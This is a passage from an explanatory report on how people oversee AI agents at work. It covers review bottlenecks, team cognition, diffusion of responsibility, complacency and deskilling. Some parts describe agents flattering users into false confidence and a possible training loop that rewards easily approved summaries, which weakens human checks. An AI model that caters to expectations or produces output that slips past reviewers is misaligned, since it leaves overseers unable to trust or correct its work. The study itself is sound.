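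People with an agent produced 50% more advertisements per worker than people with a human partner, but two people together still produced more than one person with an agent. Based on the totals, each person with an agent made roughly 5.8 advertisements in 40 minutes and each person with a human partner made 3.8, so a pair of humans made about 7.6. An employer who pays by the hour would prefer the agent, while one facing a deadline might want the second person. The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it cannot show whether the agent saved time compared with having no partner.

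Participants sent 56% more messages to an agent than to a human partner, and edited the text directly 73% less. The extra messages did not reduce output, because people were giving instructions instead of editing. Message counts are therefore a poor measure of the effort collaboration takes unless they are compared with the work the messages replace. The kind of message also seemed to matter. In teams with an agent, people who kept to the task tended to produce better advertisements, while those who chatted more sociably tended to produce worse ones. Between human partners, sociable messaging was associated with higher output. However, Ju and Aral did not randomise how people communicated, so more capable participants may simply have written different kinds of messages.

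Independent raters scored the human-AI teams' text about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images about 0.1 points lower. These teams' advertisements also resembled one another more. Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them almost five million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team did not differ detectably in how often people clicked, what each click cost or how long people read the report afterwards. The additional output therefore did not make the advertisements weaker on average.

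The experiment took place in October 2024, and current agents are much more capable. It also left out the wait for a manager or lawyer to approve advertisements, which slows many organisations down.

### When the reviewer becomes the bottleneck

A reviewer can hold up work long before she runs out of hours. Suppose the finance manager from the invoice example searches the archive of paid invoices before each approval. At ten minutes a search, she can check 6 invoices an hour. Queueing theory gives a simple result if invoices arrive at random, the length of each check also varies randomly (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), and she takes them in order. If she can check *μ* invoices an hour and *λ* arrive, the mean time from an invoice's arrival to her decision is

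1/(*μ* − *λ*) hours.

| Invoices arriving per hour | Share of her time spent checking | Mean time until a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 30 minutes | 2 |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours | 11 |
| 5.9 | 98% | 10 hours | 59 |

An increase from 5.5 to 5.9 invoices an hour adds 7% to her work but makes invoices wait five times as long, because they sometimes arrive in clusters and a reviewer with hardly any spare time needs a long time to clear each one. At 6 or more an hour, the backlog grows without limit. The manager in the example receives 60 invoices a day, or 7.5 an hour over an eight-hour day. If she searched the archive for every invoice, she would fall another 12 behind each day.

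Rejected work makes the queue even longer because it comes back to be checked again. If 4 new invoices arrive each hour and she sends a quarter of everything she checks back for correction, she does 5.3 checks an hour. An invoice then spends an average of two hours with her, up from 30 minutes, not counting the time someone else takes to correct it.

Adding people helps only if they divide the work. If 5.5 invoices arrive an hour, a second manager taking invoices from the same queue would cut the mean time an invoice spends in the system from two hours to about 13 minutes. If both managers instead had to check every invoice, one after the other, the mean would rise to four hours.

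Real offices don't follow these assumptions exactly, but firms that use agents to write software seem to have run into the same problem. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, assigned tasks and calendar entries. They compared firms that adopted coding agents early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Adoption raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests, the bundles of changes that developers submit for review, by 23%. It had no statistically significant effect on the number of tasks that firms completed, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks didn't seem to have become larger either, based on how long Chen and Stratton predicted an engineer would need for each.

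Review seems to account for the difference. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. The French technology site Developpez.com reported in *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* that review time rose 49% and requests for revision nearly doubled. In the invoice queue, a 23% rise in arrivals from 4.5 an hour would triple the mean time to a decision, from 40 minutes to a little over two hours, even if no check took longer and no invoice came back.

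Because Chen and Stratton did not assign agents to firms at random, their result depends on the assumption that early and late adopters would have developed in the same way without agents. They defend this assumption by pointing out that the time firms take to approve new software varies for reasons unrelated to their growth. They have since extended the data to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) had argued in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that agents write code faster than developers can read it, and he found that the updated results supported this.

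*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar loss between writing code and releasing it among individual developers. The study followed more than 100,000 users of GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and matched each adopter of AI tools with a similar user from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work unsupervised, saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes to their code and submitted 2.5 times as many pull requests, but published only 1.3 times as many releases.

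Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How much extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. They estimate a value of 0.25, which is close to that. To see what it implies, take a single stage that gives code and human review equal weight:

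output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If code and review both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while review stays the same raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

This evidence is less direct than Chen and Stratton's, because Demirer and colleagues infer the human bottleneck from the shrinking gains and do not measure how long reviews take. Developers may also have used AI to start many small projects they never meant to release. Firms and developers did not produce less overall in either study. An individual change may wait longer for approval, and reviewers may do more of the work, while total output stays the same or grows a little.

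### When it pays to skip the check

A reviewer who cannot keep up can check less. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models how people settle into doing so. A user may reason through an AI's answer independently, develop it together with the AI, audit it before use, check only when the stakes are high, or accept it by default. People move between these strategies depending on how competent the AI seems, how many errors they notice, and how laborious checking feels. Those who care mostly about getting a lot done tend to drift towards accepting by default. They then notice fewer errors, so they have little reason to start checking again. Hila calls this "throughput lock-in".

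Hila describes the result for the group as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, yet everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated. The paper assumes that the payoffs have this form, but the time spent on checks and repairs can produce it on its own. Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, each hand a report to an agent. Checking a report takes 20 minutes and, for simplicity, catches every error. An unchecked report later needs 30 minutes of repairs on average, which they share equally.

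| | Ben checks | Ben skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana checks** | Ana 20 minutes, Ben 20 | Ana 35, Ben 15 |
| **Ana skips** | Ana 15, Ben 35 | Ana 30, Ben 30 |

Ana saves five minutes by skipping the check, whatever Ben does, because she avoids 20 minutes of checking and takes on only 15 minutes of extra repairs. The same is true for Ben. If both skip, each loses 30 minutes instead of the 20 they would have spent checking. In a department of six that shared all repairs, the temptation would be stronger, since skipping would add only five minutes to Ana's repairs. She might also look slow beside colleagues who skip. Hila argues that this kind of pressure can lead careful users to delegate like everyone else.

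The dilemma depends on how reliable the agent is. If an unchecked report led to less than 20 minutes of repairs on average, Ana and Ben would both be right to skip the check. If it led to more than 40, each would check out of self-interest. What is best for one of them conflicts with what is best for both only between those values. Hila offers no data on how often real workplaces fall into that range, and expects some people to keep checking because they value accuracy or understanding for its own sake.

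Organisations can change the incentives through audits, penalties or rules about disclosing AI use. If Ana and Ben each had to repair their own reports, each would spend 30 minutes if they skipped the check and 20 if they did it, so both would check. This works only if the firm can trace an error to the person who let it through and that person had time to look for it.

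## What does research on teams say about coordinating with an AI agent?

A manager with the time and incentive to check an agent's work may still check the wrong thing. The firm's IT team knew that the agent could not read the archive of paid invoices, but the finance manager who approved the duplicate payment did not. Psychologists study such problems as part of team cognition, which is how team members hold and exchange the knowledge they need to work together. Their three main accounts of it were all developed by studying teams of people.

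### Three accounts of what a team knows

Shared mental models are team members' compatible understandings of the task and of how the team works. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, give the example of a sales team whose members all count the same minimum profit as success. The idea came from watching expert teams, which can often coordinate without talking. To measure shared mental models, researchers may ask each member how closely pairs of concepts are related, such as altitude and zoom for a drone crew, then compare the answers with one another or with an expert's. Comparing them with an expert's can reveal mistakes that members share.

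The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed a different account, transactive memory, in which team members do not need to know the same things as long as they know who knows what. A designer who cannot fix a hardware fault can get it fixed quickly if she knows which colleague understands hardware. This works only if people specialise in different things, trust one another's expertise and divide the work accordingly.

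Nancy Cooke, who studies how crews work together, argues that a team's knowledge lies in its communication, an account called interactive team cognition. In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) point out that a team can have all the right knowledge and still fail if its members do not pass it on. They therefore measure who tells what to whom, and when.

Teams with better team cognition tend to perform better, though the link is moderate. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues pooled 107 correlations from 7,775 teams and found an average correlation of 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.39) after correcting for imprecise measurement. That corresponds to about 12% of the variation in performance. The correlation was 0.39 for knowledge that members share, as in shared mental models, and 0.29 for knowledge that they divide, as in transactive memory. A smaller review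 from 2010 found a stronger link for divided knowledge, so the order is not settled. The correlations also don't establish causation, since success may help team members understand one another.

Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, used a nearly identical body of studies to examine when the link is stronger. It was 0.35 for teams that worked in one place, but 0.23 for teams in one place that communicated electronically. They had expected the opposite, reasoning that people who see less of each other depend more on a shared understanding. The link also looked weaker where particular members held authority (0.28, against 0.35), but that difference disappeared when they controlled for how each study measured team cognition. Because an overseer has authority over an agent and deals with it through a screen, the lower figures may be a better guide to her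 situation, if results from human teams apply to it at all.

### Replacing a team-mate with a machine

Cooke, Demir and McNeese tested a software teammate in a simulated drone crew of three. For each target, the navigator sends the details, the pilot and photographer agree on a height and speed, and the photographer confirms when the picture is good. Thirty crews flew five missions of up to 40 minutes, communicating only by text. Ten crews had a novice human pilot, ten had a software pilot, and ten had an experimenter as pilot, who followed a script to request and share information at the right moments.

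Developers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory built the software from rules that imitate human memory and attention. It was not a language model, and participants had to follow a template so that it could process their messages.

| | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Crew's efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
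| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Status updates volunteered | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first and last mission | 5.5 and 5.8 | 14.2 and 7.4 | 17.9 and 12.7 |

The difference in mission scores between the software and novice crews could be due to chance. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, the journal version of the study, that software could serve as a full team-mate but first needs to get better at working in a team.

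The software pilot flew much better without people. In 120 test runs with simple simulated partners, it averaged 889 points for its own flying, more than the novices scored. With two human partners, it averaged 608. Malfunctions may explain some of the drop, since the software stopped responding during four missions and its scores varied widely. Even so, a firm that tests an agent alone or with simulated users may overestimate how well it will perform with staff.

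The crews' messages suggest one reason for the difference. In all-human crews, questions about what others were doing became rarer with practice, presumably because people learned to supply information before anyone asked, but such questions did not become rarer in crews with the software pilot. Cooke and colleagues describe these crews as "pulling" information (asking for it) more than "pushing" it (volunteering it). That description is a little misleading, because they asked fewer questions than the other crews throughout. They also volunteered less, and their communication showed little sign of improving.

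Crews with the expert pilot did best on every performance measure. When an unexpected problem came up, such as a new target, their odds of dealing with it were about four times those of the novice crews. Their navigators and photographers had only ordinary training, so one member who communicates at the right time may improve a whole crew. But the expert also flew better than the novices, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of communication from that of flying skill.

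In an earlier experiment, Cooke and colleagues gave 20 crews human pilots but told half the crews that the pilot was software. Crews improved with practice, but their members' understanding of the task did not become detectably more alike. This fits Cooke's view that interaction matters more than shared knowledge, although 20 crews are too few to rule out a modest change. What crews were told about the pilot made no detectable difference to their performance, but people who thought the pilot was software rated the pilot more highly and were keener to fly with the same one again.

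In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2023) ran an experiment with a video game in which players gather ingredients for a recipe. According to Harvard Business Review's *When AI Teammates Come On Board, Performance Drops* (2024), 110 pairs played 12 rounds, and after the sixth a software player replaced one member of some pairs. Those pairs then gathered three fewer ingredients on average than pairs that stayed together. Columbia Business School's *Understanding How AI Affects Team Performance* reports that people paired with the software player distrusted it, and became more suspicious after playing with it.

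The software played better than the vast majority of people, so lack of skill cannot explain the loss. Columbia Business School describes a coordination failure in which people anticipated their partner's movements less well and bumped into them more often. People also gathered less themselves. Teams of low and medium skill performed worse, but highly skilled teams did not, perhaps because their routines could accommodate a new partner. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that the loss was especially large in the short term.

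Some of the loss relative to unchanged pairs may come from losing a familiar partner, whoever the replacement is. An entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2019) that appears to describe this experiment includes a plan to account for this by replacing the team-mate with another person in some teams. The three-ingredient figure does not use that comparison, so it probably overstates the effect of the new partner being a machine. The entry dates the experiment to between October 2019 and February 2020.

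Current agents can discuss a plan in ordinary language, but the drone pilot and the game's software player could not, so we can infer little from the size of these losses about an agent deployed in 2026. Results are mixed even among older systems. In *Who/What Is My Teammate?*, an experiment with a simulated emergency response, teams that mixed people and AI did better than all-human teams. Members' perceptions of their team's shared understanding did not predict how well it performed.

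### Transactive memory with generative AI

In *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) examined whether transactive memory describes how people work with generative AI. They interviewed 14 people who regularly used it at work for tasks such as writing, programming and finding information.

The theory describes the human side reasonably well. The people interviewed had learned what the AI was good at, much as they would with a colleague, and gave it suitable tasks. But the AI could learn what they knew only from the current conversation, and one interviewee described each new chat as "like a restart". Human colleagues remember who knows what, so they can also take a question to the right person without being told to.

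The people Meske and colleagues interviewed kept using the AI but checked its answers. According to Meske and colleagues, the theory implies that people should instead stop consulting a source they consider unreliable. The interviewees trusted the AI more when it reworded text whose content they had already checked than when it supplied new facts. Meske and colleagues propose that people's mental directory of who knows what also records when a source's answers need checking. The interviewees still divided work with the AI, but only the person assigned tasks, and the AI waited for instructions.

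Fourteen interviews can show that these patterns exist, but not how common they are. The interviews also relied on people's own accounts, many of them about pasting text into a chatbot and copying out the result. An agent that keeps a record of past work and acts over many steps may forget less and wait less. The finding that people check selectively seems more likely to last, because it does not depend on how much the software remembers.

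One-way coordination does not always reduce output. In Ju and Aral's experiment with advertisements, people working with an agent instructed more and edited less than people working with a human partner, but they produced more per worker. That task had no hidden information like the archive of paid invoices, so directing the agent may have been enough.

### What this means for an overseer

None of these studies tested someone supervising a current agent at work. Hughes and Habli found that in 18 of the 54 studies they analysed, the person's role was to accept or reject an AI's recommendation. But games were the most common application, and most studies paired one person with one AI. What the three accounts imply for an overseer is therefore an extrapolation:

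| | Shared mental models | Transactive memory | Interactive team cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She will know what the agent is doing if** | she understands its procedure well enough to predict its next step | she knows what information it has, and who can tell her about the rest | it reports what matters before she has to decide |
| **A handover will fail if** | her successor has a different picture of the task, or an update has changed the agent's procedure | her successor does not know whom to ask, or the agent has lost its record of earlier work | her successor inherits the files but has never practised working with the agent |
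| **She will misjudge its competence if** | she assumes it works as a human clerk would | she trusts it on every question because it is good at one | she relies on how it performed without human partners |

Each account identifies a different failure behind the €48,000 payment. The manager may have had the wrong mental model of the agent, assuming that because it could match an invoice to an order, it would also notice that the firm had already paid the invoice, as an experienced clerk might. Better agreement with the agent would not have helped, since both already treated the match as sufficient. In *Alignment-Process-Outcome*, Li, Zhu and Narechania (2026) make a similar point about collaboration in general: a team whose members agree closely can work smoothly towards a mediocre result.

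Transactive memory fits the case better, because the vendor and the firm's IT team had the necessary knowledge between them, but the manager did not know to ask either. A short list of the records the agent can read, with the name of someone who knows about each, would have shown her where the gap was.

Interactive team cognition implies that even a correct list helps little if it stays in a folder. She would need to see in the memo, before she signs, that nobody has compared the invoice with past payments. But she may soon stop reading a warning that appears on all 60 memos a day, and the agent cannot limit it to likely duplicates without access to the archive. The firm would do better to give the agent that access and use the memo for problems that vary from one invoice to the next.

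Lou and colleagues distinguish between perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A log of the agent's actions helps mainly with the first. The manager could read that the agent had matched an invoice to an order but not understand what it had left out, or anticipate that it would do the same with the next duplicate. Lou and colleagues also warn that an AI may create false confidence by catering to what its user expects. If she asked the agent whether everything was in order and it reassured her, she would still know little about which records it had searched.

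Suppose the manager later learns that one supplier often sends invoices twice, and starts searching the archive whenever that supplier's name appears, but never writes this down. When she goes on leave, a deputy takes over her queue of invoices and her right to approve them, but doesn't know to make this check. A written note might be enough if the deputy only lacks information. If the difficulty is in interacting with the agent, the deputy would also need to practise with the manager before she leaves, including on cases where the agent makes a mistake.

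Research on how teams handle failures gives some support for practising. Lematta studied drone crews with a software pilot over ten missions in which the pilot or other automated equipment sometimes failed. The best crews communicated in more varied ways than the others. Trying out new ways of communicating may have helped them cope, but stronger crews may simply have had more useful things to say.

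### Can a tool be part of a team?

One objection is that an invoice agent is a tool, with no mental model that anyone could share. Hughes and Habli point out that researchers have no agreed test for when an AI stops being a tool and becomes a team-mate. If the word "team" is only a metaphor, theories about human teams may lead firms to expect an understanding that the software does not have.

Much of the research can do without that assumption, because coordination leaves traces that anyone can measure. For each target in the drone task, Cooke and colleagues record the time *I* at which the navigator passes on the information, the time *N* at which the pilot and photographer negotiate, and the time *F* at which the photographer confirms a good picture. They then calculate

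κ = (*F* − *I*)/(*F* − *N*).

If the information arrives at minute 0, the negotiation at minute 2 and the confirmation at minute 5, κ is 5/3, or about 1.7. If the information arrives at minute 3 instead, κ is 2/3. A value below one means the information came too late for the negotiation. The calculation is the same whether the pilot is a person or a program.

A firm could adapt the measure by setting *I* to the time when the manager learns what the agent has not checked, *N* to when she opens the memo, and *F* to when she signs. In the case of the duplicate payment, she learned about the archive a month after signing, so κ is negative.

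The firm could test the manager's understanding of the agent just as easily. It could show her 20 past invoices, ask what the agent would recommend for each and which records it would search, and compare her answers with what the agent did. This test doesn't assume that the agent understands her.

The objection does limit what a firm can learn from research on human teams. A human clerk who saw the manager approving payments without opening the archive might realise that she had misunderstood his job, and tell her. An invoice agent will not correct her unless someone has designed it to, so the firm has to find out for itself what the manager wrongly believes about the agent.

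## Why do people check less when responsibility is shared?

After paying €48,000 twice, the firm might require a second manager to approve every large payment as a safeguard. Each manager may then check less carefully because the other could catch a mistake. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and first studied it in emergencies.

### From emergencies to shared work

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students in New York discuss college life over an intercom, each alone in a room. The other voices were recordings. In one, a man mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later began to stammer, choke and ask for help. Some students believed that nobody else was listening, while others believed that one or four more people were, but could not tell how those people reacted.

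| Other people the student thought were listening | Went for help before the seizure ended | Went for help within six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% of 13 students | 100% |
| One | 62% of 26 students | 85% |
| Four | 31% of 13 students | 62% |

Many of the students who stayed in their rooms were trembling or sweating when the experimenter came in, so they were not indifferent. They also said that the other listeners had not influenced them, so a firm may not learn much by asking its managers whether they rely on each other's checks.

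If real listeners had acted independently at these rates, at least one would have gone for help before the man's seizure ended about 85% of the time, whether one, two or five people were listening. The extra listeners would have roughly made up for each person being less likely to help.

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 comparisons with more than 7,700 participants. People were less likely to help when others were present (*g* = −0.35), but the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because people recognise those faster. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2020) used security-camera recordings of 219 street disputes in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten disputes, and someone was more likely to intervene when more people were there. Both results can be true,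 because a larger crowd can contain more helpers even if each person is less likely to help. People in a street can also see one another step forward. Two managers who approve payments at separate desks are more like the students on the intercom, who couldn't see one another, and a duplicate invoice is less obvious than a dangerous emergency.

People in an office usually do some work on a shared task, but they may put less effort into it than they would alone, which is called social loafing. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), Latané, Williams and Harkins asked students wearing blindfolds and headphones to shout as loudly as they could. The students shouted 82% as intensely as they did alone when they believed one other person was shouting with them, and 74% as intensely when they believed five others were. They were actually shouting alone, so poor coordination cannot explain the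 drop.

Karau and Williams (1993), in *Social Loafing*, pooled 163 comparisons from 78 studies and found that effort fell by an average of 0.44 standard deviations on shared tasks. People loafed less, or not at all, when someone could evaluate their individual work, when the task mattered to them, when their contribution was not redundant, and when they expected their colleagues to do badly. To explain this, Karau and Williams propose that people work hard on a shared task only if they expect their effort to affect an outcome they care about.

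The second approver in the finance department would meet most of the conditions for loafing. Both managers read the same memo, so her check is largely redundant. The payment record shows her signature, but not whether she opened the archive of paid invoices. She also has no reason to think her colleague is careless.

### How a second checker can make things worse

If one manager catches 80% of the agent's errors, she misses 20%. Two managers who each catch 80%, and whose lapses are unrelated, together miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But if each relaxes and catches only 50%, together they miss 25%, which is worse than one careful manager. Two managers who each catch a share *c* of the errors together miss (1 − *c*)² of them, so they do worse than the single manager if *c* is below about 55%.

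This assumes that one manager's lapses are unrelated to the other's, but people who read the same memo tend to overlook the same things. At the extreme, they miss exactly the same errors and the second check adds nothing. The right-hand column of this table shows a case midway between unrelated lapses and complete overlap:

| Errors each manager catches | Both miss, if their lapses are unrelated | Both miss, if their lapses half overlap |
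|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 12% |
| 70% | 9% | 19.5% |
| 60% | 16% | 28% |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5% |

If the two managers' lapses half overlap, a drop from 80% to 70% cancels nearly all the benefit of having a second manager. For the duplicate invoice, their lapses would probably have overlapped completely, because neither manager's memo would have mentioned the archive.

People may also check less carefully when the other checker is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had people look for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had inspected them and marked the defects it found. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. People working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Both groups inspected almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and reported high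 effort. Those working with the robot apparently paid less attention to what they were looking at, which a firm would not notice from records of how long its reviewers spend on each item.

### The same errors from a tool, an "AI employee" and a person

Wiles and colleagues tested whether managers check work differently when they think of an AI system as a member of staff. They had surveyed 1,261 managers, 23% of whom reported AI agents on their organisation's charts, and 857 returned for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to find errors planted in five documents. Human resources managers checked job descriptions, and finance managers checked budgets.

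All managers in the same field reviewed the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied who had supposedly drafted them. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool, while others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, or from Alex, a human employee who did. However, the managers had only "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart. Some of the effect could therefore come from how long the manager had supposedly known the system, rather than from the label.

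Across all 813 managers, calling the system an employee had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The effects appeared among managers whose own organisations list AI agents on their charts:

| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | All managers: change with AI employee | Agents on the chart: AI tool | Agents on the chart: change with AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review (0 to 1) | 0.48 | close to zero | 0.44 | −0.07 |
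| Share of errors caught | 41% | close to zero | 37% | −7 points |
| Requests for another review when this could cost them | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability they assigned to themselves | 59% | −1 point | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability they assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors that managers caught with the share of their flags that were correct. It fell from 0.44 to about 0.37, which Wiles and colleagues report as a 16% drop in error detection. Requests for review rose 44% from their starting level.

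Managers did not treat ALEX-3 like a human subordinate. In organisations with agents on the chart, managers who thought a person had written the drafts appeared to catch slightly more errors and request fewer reviews than the AI-tool group. The difference between the AI-employee and human-employee results was larger than chance would readily explain, so delegation in general does not account for the pattern. Managers may see an AI employee as someone else's responsibility, yet not feel prompted to supervise it as they would a new clerk. In an interview with the human resources magazine HRD, Wiles described the managers as "kicking it down the road".

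Asking for another review was often sensible, though. Nearly all managers asked when it was free. In the version with stakes, managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Most had caught fewer than half, so asking was usually the right choice. Among managers with agents on the chart, those who saw the AI-employee label had checked less well, but the label also made them choose correctly under this rule about 17 percentage points more often.

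The extra reviews might make up for the weaker checking. Suppose each additional reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors. With the tool label, managers catch 37% of the errors and half of the managers ask for another review, so about 51% of the errors survive. With the employee label, managers catch 30% of the errors and 72% of the managers ask for another review, so about 51% again survive. Quality would be the same, but the organisation would need 22 more reviews for every 100 managers. If the additional reviewers checked less carefully because a manager had already looked, quality would fall. Nobody carried out the additional reviews, so the experiment can't show whether they would make up for the weaker checking.

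The evidence for the subgroup is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The researchers randomised the label, but not whether a manager's organisation lists agents on its chart. Organisations that list agents are larger, and their managers use AI more often. Firm size, daily AI use and working in technology did not produce the same pattern, but some other difference between the organisations might. The subgroup is also small. If it made up 23% of the 813 managers, it contained about 190 people, or about 60 for each label. The shifts in accountability are particularly uncertain, because they differ from the results for other managers only at the 10% significance level.

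It also matters whether the researchers chose the subgroup before they saw the data, because testing enough subgroups will eventually produce a large effect by chance. The public registry entry, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists the outcomes and the characteristics the researchers balanced across the groups, but does not mention organisation charts. The full analysis plan is not public. The split by organisation chart was not Wiles and colleagues' registered primary analysis, so it is best to treat the result as a promising lead that needs replication.

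Most of these figures come from a March 2026 draft marked preliminary. In a newer version, Wiles and colleagues put the fall in error detection at 17%. The other main results are essentially unchanged, including the lack of a significant average effect.

Three published accounts of the study mention neither the subgroup nor the null average effect, so many readers will have heard a simpler story. Boston Consulting Group, where three of the four researchers work, published a summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which gives 18% fewer errors as the finding of a study of more than 1,200 managers. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, repeats the 18%, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also presents the effects as if they applied to managers in general.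 Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, and Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, do explain that the label changed little for most managers.

### When the machine is usually right

People may also check less because the AI rarely makes mistakes, even when they have no other reviewer to rely on. According to the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who also led the video-game experiment, had 181 professional recruiters each assess 44 résumés for a software engineering job. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, and told those with an AI how good it was. Recruiters with the 75% AI made better assessments than those with the 85% AI. They also spent more time on each résumé and were less likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically.

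The effort of recruiters with the weaker AI must have more than made up for its ten-point disadvantage in accuracy. Over 100 recommendations, the weaker AI makes 25 mistakes and the better one makes 15. If recruiters with the better AI corrected nothing, those with the weaker AI would have to correct more than 10 of its 25 mistakes, or 40%, to be more accurate overall. They would need to correct even more if they also overturned some correct recommendations. Dell'Acqua suggests designing the system to keep people attentive, for instance by having them think about a case before they see the AI's recommendation. He does not recommend that firms buy worse AI, and the comparison doesn't imply that they should.

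Some of this inattention is a reasonable use of time, because a check is worth less when the agent is more reliable. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models a worker who correctly weighs the effort of checking against its benefits, and shows that she may still check less than her employer would like. Their interests differ because the worker bears the effort of checking while the employer bears most of the harm from an error. Very small differences in workers' ability to verify an AI's output can also lead to very different behavior.

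A bonus could bring the manager's interests closer to the firm's, but the bonus per error has to grow as errors get rarer. Suppose the manager would need €2 to make up for the effort of checking an invoice, and checking catches 80% of errors. If one invoice in ten is wrong, a bonus of €25 for each error she catches makes checking just worthwhile. If one in a hundred is wrong, the bonus has to be €250, although the firm pays it a tenth as often. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) cites a stronger result by Bastani and Cachon, who show that motivating people to stay vigilant can become more expensive overall as AI errors become rarer.

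Rare errors are also harder to notice, even for people who are trying. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Total misses still fell, from about 35 per 1,000 images to 3, because there were so few tools to miss. Similarly, a better agent can reduce a firm's total errors while making the reviewer worse at catching those that remain.

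### Fatigue and lost skill

Attention also declines over a single session. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving around a dial and report the occasional jump of twice the usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half-hour. Approving an agent's routine requests all afternoon is similarly monotonous. Developers who use coding agents describe "approval fatigue", in which they stop paying attention to what they approve.

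Skill may decline over months, because people who let a machine do a task get less practice at it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

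Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these problems come from how companies design agents. Agents produce plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. Users must follow this output while doing their own work, and the software interrupts them with requests for approval. As the agent takes on more, users understand less of what it is doing and become less able to step in. Mitchell and her colleagues sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar point in 1983, that automation leaves people with the rare, difficult cases but takes away the routine practice that would prepare them.

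The August 2026 paper is a position paper with no new experiment, and the studies it cites support some parts of its argument better than others. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers supervising coding agents trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is good evidence that overseers take shortcuts, but not that they have become less capable. Another cited study measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people were writing, not supervising an agent, and brain connectivity is a poor measure of how many errors someone catches.

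Mitchell and colleagues also propose a feedback loop, the most speculative part of their argument. Developers may use people's approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version of an agent. If tired overseers readily approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training could make agents produce more of them, which would make careful checking even harder. Each step is plausible, but the paper presents the loop only as a possibility and does not measure it in any deployed agent.

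Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions in several steps, which the user is expected to authorise. This difference makes adaptation harder and mistakes more serious, but it does not show that people cannot adapt. A study that followed people overseeing agents for a year or two, and regularly tested how many errors they caught, would provide much better evidence than either side has now.

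### Telling the causes apart

Weak checking can therefore have at least four causes, and they can look identical in the records: the manager approves almost everything, including a wrong payment. Their signs differ once a firm varies the conditions under which she works:

| Cause | Sign | How the firm could look for it |
|---|---|---|
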